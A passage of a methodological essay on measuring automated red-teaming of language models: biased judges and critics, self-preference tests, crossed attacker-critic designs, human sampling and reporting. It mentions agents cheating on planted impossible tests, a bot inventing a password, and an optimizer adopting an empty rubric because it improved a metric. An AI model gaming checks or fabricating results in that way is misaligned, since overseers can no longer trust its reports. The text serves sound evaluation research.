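A judge from another family avoids that problem but may make the same mistakes. In *Into the Gray Zone* (2026), judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed with one another, but all three recorded more successes than human readers did, so their agreement didn't reveal the error. After the researchers added a correction step, the success rate GPT-5.2 recorded for attacks on GPT-5 fell from 90% to 70%, which was within 5% of the human figure.

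*Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026) uses such agreement as evidence that its trained attacker doesn't depend on the model that supplied the rewards. Three other models re-scored 400 stored attacks and agreed with the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 97.8% to 99.0% of them. But the check only covered finished attacks, so it can't show what the attacker would have learned from another model's rewards.

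A classifier may also be less independent than it looks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) tested two ways of choosing the best of many replies from old Llama 2 models, one using the final judge itself and the other using a separate scorer. The separate scorer lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only modestly. Perhaps there was little judge hacking to remove, but the scorer and the judge also probably shared many mistakes, because in the method being reproduced, both had been trained in the same way on the same kind of data.

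Checking the environment works best when a failure leaves a definite trace, such as a changed order in the shop's database. Tang and colleagues used a written rule to decide a vaguer question, whether the attacker's plan in their crime simulation was more violent or destructive than its objective required. They set the required level from the objective alone and applied a keyword classifier only to the attacker's text, not to the judge's verdict. They report 94.3% precision and 95.2% recall per run. The precision rests on human judgement, because people read every turn the classifier flagged. The recall depends on labels from Claude Opus 5, because only Opus labelled the turns the classifier did not flag.

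### When a shared critic is good enough

A shared critic is a reasonable way to rank attacks with little compute if a held-out judge, an environment check or a person decides what counts as a success. The critic's mistakes can then waste messages but can't cause a failed attack to be reported as a success. This setup is enough when the testers only want examples of failures to fix. Chouldechova's team similarly distinguish red-teaming that proves a failure exists from red-teaming that measures how common failures are.

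A low attack success rate from the same set-up is much weaker evidence that a target is safe, because the critic may have dropped the promising attacks. Using one model for both roles is also riskier in long searches and in systems that rely on the critic for new ideas.

Disclosing that one model fills two roles doesn't make the overlap harmless. In *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a test of web agents, GPT-5 judges every run and also powers some of the agents. The paper discloses this and checks GPT-5's labels against human annotation on a sample of runs. Such a check should compare the judge's errors on runs by GPT-5 agents with its errors on other runs, because a high overall agreement rate can hide a bias towards one agent.

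### A test with four scores

Testers can measure self-preference on attacks before they start a search. Models X and Y each write one attack for every test goal. Both then score all the attacks without seeing who wrote them, in fresh conversations, with the same instructions and in random order. Suppose the average scores out of 10 are:

| | Scored by X | Scored by Y |
|---|---|---|
| X's attacks | 7.2 | 6.1 |
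| Y's attacks | 6.4 | 6.3 |

X scores its own attacks 1.1 points higher than Y does. Some of that could be general generosity, and X also scores Y's attacks 0.1 points higher than Y does. Subtracting one difference from the other gives

(7.2 − 6.1) − (6.4 − 6.3) = 1.0.

To see what this number measures, suppose each average is the sum of three parts:

score = quality of the attacks + generosity of the judge + self-preference, if the judge wrote them.

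In the first bracket, both judges score X's attacks, so their quality cancels out. What remains is X's generosity minus Y's, plus X's self-preference. In the second bracket, the quality of Y's attacks cancels out, which leaves X's generosity minus Y's, minus Y's self-preference. Subtracting the second bracket from the first removes the generosity of both judges and leaves

X's self-preference + Y's self-preference = 1.0.

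We can't tell from the four scores how much of this total comes from X and how much from Y. X scores its own attacks 0.8 points above Y's, which could mean that X favours itself or that its attacks are better. Human scorers can settle this by rating both sets of attacks blind on the same scale. X's self-preference is then 0.8 minus the lead that people give X's attacks, and Y's is 0.2 plus that lead.

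| Lead people give X's attacks | X's self-preference | Y's self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 |

A total of zero wouldn't prove that both models are fair either, because one could overrate its own attacks by a point while the other underrates its own by the same amount.

*CompanionBench* used a cheaper way to attribute the bias to one judge. For each conversation, it subtracted the other judges' average score from GPT-5.1's. It then took the average difference for OpenAI's models and subtracted the average difference for neutral models, which shared a family with none of the judges. Excluding GPT-5.1's own conversations, the result was +0.169 in English and +0.263 in Chinese. A red-teaming version would need attacks from a third model and scores from an unrelated judge. It would still count a preference for a certain style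 as self-preference if X wrote in that style and the third model didn't, so human labels remain the better reference.

### What can spoil the four-cell test

The subtraction works only if both judges use the scale the same way. Suppose neither has any self-preference, but Y scores X's attacks 0.4 points above its own, and X spreads its scores three times as widely. X will then score its own attacks 1.2 points above Y's, and the subtraction will give a bias of 0.8. Converting each judge's scores to ranks, or adjusting them to the same spread, reduces this problem. Scores that crowd the top of the scale also distort the result.

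A measured bias could also be due to chance. If each model makes one attack on every goal, testers can compute the contrast for each goal and average the results. If those contrasts have a standard deviation of 2 points, 50 goals give a 95% margin of about 0.6 points, so an average of 1.0 would be distinguishable from zero. With 10 goals, the margin would be about 1.4 points, and the same average could be due to chance. Testers can also use Roytburg and colleagues' control, which compares only attacks with the same verified outcome, such as two that both failed, so that uncertainty about hard cases isn't mistaken for favouritism.

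Tang and colleagues' published scores allow a rough version of this measurement, though the GPT judge is related, but not identical, to the GPT attacker. The scores are the average probability, in per cent, that a move in the crime simulation would not fail.

| | Doubao-1.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.6's moves | 85.1 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5's moves | 78.6 | 66.1 |

The contrast is 9.5 − 12.5, or −3.0 points. Replacing the GPT models with Gemini 2.5 Pro as attacker and Gemini 3 Flash as judge gives +2.9. Neither result is evidence of bias, because judges' scores for unrelated attackers deviated from the other judges' scores by −6.5 to +5.1 points in the paper's measure.

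With more than two models, a regression can replace the hand calculation. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a statistical framework for assessing automated graders along with the main evaluation results. For the attack test, the regression could have one term for each model that writes attacks, one for each model that judges them, and one for cases where the same model does both. Extra terms could adjust for the attack's length or its goal.

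A constant bonus for its own attacks doesn't change how X ranks them, so testers should also compare X's ranking of several of its attacks for the same goal with a human ranking. If the two rankings agree no more often than they would by chance, X is a poor node critic even if its average self-preference is zero.

### Crossing the roles in a real search

The four-cell test uses fixed attacks, so it can't show what a biased critic does to later ones. *ATTCK-R* explains the problem: the judge's verdict on each turn feeds into the attacker's plan, so one wrong verdict can redirect the rest of the conversation. To measure that effect, testers have to run the search with every combination of attacker and critic, against the same target and with the same goals. One held-out judge then scores all the results. Suppose these are the ASRs:

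| | Critic X | Critic Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker X | 30% | 38% |
| Attacker Y | 36% | 34% |

Critic Y does better than critic X on average (36% against 33%), so comparing only the first row would mix the effect of separation with the effect of a better critic. The two shared pairs average 32%, and the two separate pairs average 37%. Each model appears once as attacker and once as critic in both averages, so the 5-point gap is an estimate of how much sharing a model reduces performance, after removing overall differences in ability.

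Detecting such a gap takes many searches. With 50 independent searches in each cell, the 95% margin on the gap would be about 13 points. A 5-point margin would take about 350 searches per cell, or 1,400 in all. Using the same goals in every cell should help, because some goals are harder for every pair. Repeating them also reduces the effect of chance, but the result then applies mainly to those goals.

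All four cells need the same number of messages to the target. If the critic can stop a search, a lenient critic will use fewer messages than a strict one, and the comparison will reflect both when the critic stops and how well it ranks. It is simpler to let every search use its whole budget and log when the critic would have stopped. The budget alone has a large effect on ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified test requests to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each and got an ASR of 83%, while an earlier paper had reported 31% for single attempts at the same requests.

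A crossed re-run should include a search that chooses its nodes at random, because in Jao and Lampinen's audits most of the gain from beam search came without any ranking. If critics X and Y both do no better than random selection, it hardly matters which of them shares a model with the attacker.

Each search should submit the same number of results to the held-out judge, since extra attempts give that judge more chances to make a mistake. Submitting only the critic's top-ranked reply measures the search and the final choice together. Having the held-out judge score every reply shows whether the search found a failure that the critic missed.

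The held-out judge can also favour one cell, because different critics may steer a search towards different kinds of reply, and the judge's error rates may vary with the kind of reply. This can happen even if the judge's overall accuracy is the same in every cell. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge that is right 80% of the time on two equally vulnerable targets gives them expected ASRs of 46% and 60%. People should therefore read some results from every cell.

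The software around the judges can also cause them to miss the same violations. When Alotaibi and Ahmed compared their three judges, they kept the instructions and a 2,000-character limit on replies the same, so that only the judge model varied. That is good practice for comparing judges, but all three would miss a violation that starts after the cut-off.

### How many attacks people should read

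Suppose people read a random sample of 100 accepted attacks and find that 80 are real successes. The estimated precision is 80%, and its 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.078,

or about 8 points. Reading 25 attacks would give a margin of 16 points, and reading 400 would give 4. The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. If all 100 attacks turned out to be real, it would give a margin of zero, although a false positive rate of up to 3% among accepted attacks could easily produce that result.

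The formula also assumes the attacks are independent. If the 100 attacks come from ten goals with ten attacks each, and the correlation between the judge's errors within a goal is 0.5, they provide only as much information as 18 independent attacks, and the margin grows to about 18 points. Reading one attack from each of many goals would give a smaller margin for the same hours of work.

In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, people spent about 200 hours labelling feedback from five models on 366 faulty programs. If they labelled one piece of feedback per program and model, each label took between six and seven minutes. At that rate, one reader would need about 11 hours to label 100 attacks. The labels were worth the effort, because a correction fitted to them left a maximum error of 1.2%, compared with 14.8% for majority voting among 14 judges and 2.8% for rejecting an output whenever at least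 four judges objected.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends checking judges against a representative human-labelled sample. The Network has ten members, including the EU, the UK and the US. Among the techniques it suggests is **prediction-powered inference**, which uses human labels to correct a judge's average:

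corrected rate = judge's rate on all attempts + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample.

Suppose a judge records success on 30% of 1,000 attempts. People read a random 200 of them and find 50 successes, while the judge recorded 60 in the same sample. The judge overcounted by 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 25%. If the judge and the readers disagreed on 22 of the 200, the margin of error is about 5 points, compared with 6 for the human labels alone. A more accurate judge would reduce it further. This method estimates the success rate per attempt. To estimate the attack success rate per goal, people would need to determine the outcome of whole searches.

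### Reading what the search threw away

A sample of accepted attacks can be used to estimate the judge's precision, but not how many real successes it rejected. Suppose the same search also produced 1,900 rejected replies. Most are probably plain refusals, so if readers sampled at random, most of their reading would go to easy cases. They can instead read a larger share of the replies with doubtful scores and weight the results by the number of replies in each score group.

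| Critic's score | Rejected nodes | Nodes read | Real successes found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | 200 | 50 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 to 6 | 500 | 30 | 1 | 17 |
| 1 to 3 | 1,200 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,900 | 100 | 7 | 41 |

If 80 of the 100 accepted attacks were real, the critic found 80 of about 121 real successes, a recall of 66%. Without the weighting, we would estimate 133 missed successes from the 7 found in 100 readings, instead of 41. The zero in the bottom group is uncertain, because a critic with a serious blind spot may put its mistakes there, and 20 readings can't rule out a success rate of up to about 14%, or nearly 170 nodes.

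A topic check prunes some candidates before they reach the target, so the testers have to send a sample of these to the target after the search to get replies they can read. To find out whether pruned nodes would have led to successes later, the testers can continue the search from 40 pruned nodes and 40 surviving ones from the same round, with the same budget for each. If 10 of the pruned nodes and 12 of the survivors lead to successes, the critic's choices made little difference, whereas counts of 2 and 12 would mean the pruning was useful.

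Testers can also include goals that the attacker cannot achieve. Wahi plants test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a success on one reveals cheating. In the shop test, the testers could ask the attacker to extract a staff password that they never gave to the bot. The bot might invent one, and a careless judge would count it as a success. Every success recorded for such a goal is false, so the share of these goals marked as successes gives the false positive rate of a whole search, including the effect of repeated attempts.

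### What to report

Official guidance on automated evaluation doesn't yet settle how red-teaming should separate its roles. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a US draft on benchmarks, released in January 2026. The Network's July 2026 document excludes red-teaming, but its advice to choose prompts and settings on one set of items and report results on another still applies. It suggests using 20% to 30% of the items for the final evaluation as a starting point. With 50 test goals, that leaves at most 15, and an ASR of 40% would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. The document also notes that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage.

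A red-teaming report needs at least the following. The entries on the right are invented for the shop test.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and version in each role | Attacker and critic: model X, September version; target: shop bot 4.2; held-out judge: model Z |
| Shared context | The critic starts a fresh conversation for every node and sees the message, reply and rule; the attacker sees scores but no reasons |
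| Stopping rule | Each search uses its full budget; the critic cannot end it |
| Budget | 60 messages to the target for each of 50 goals, with three repeats |
| Judge error rates | Precision and recall for both judges, with margins, sample sizes and separate figures for each target and method |
| Missing scores | Critic refusals and unreadable outputs, counted separately |
| ASR from both judges | Critic 44%, held-out judge 31%, averaged over the repeats, with goals as the denominator |

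Missing scores belong on the list because a default value can make a broken judge look more accurate. In an early version of Wahi's system, a model rewriting a judge's instructions replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer contained ratings, so the software recorded the default of 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error against the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric as an improvement.

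Other researchers can check these figures only if the testers keep full records. The Network recommends storing the tested model's logs and the judge's logs, with the model versions, provider, settings and code version for each run. For a tree search, the records should include every pruned node, its score and the reason for its removal. Alotaibi and Ahmed would have had to rerun their searches to extend their judge comparison to the other targets in their main test, because they had not saved the replies from those runs.
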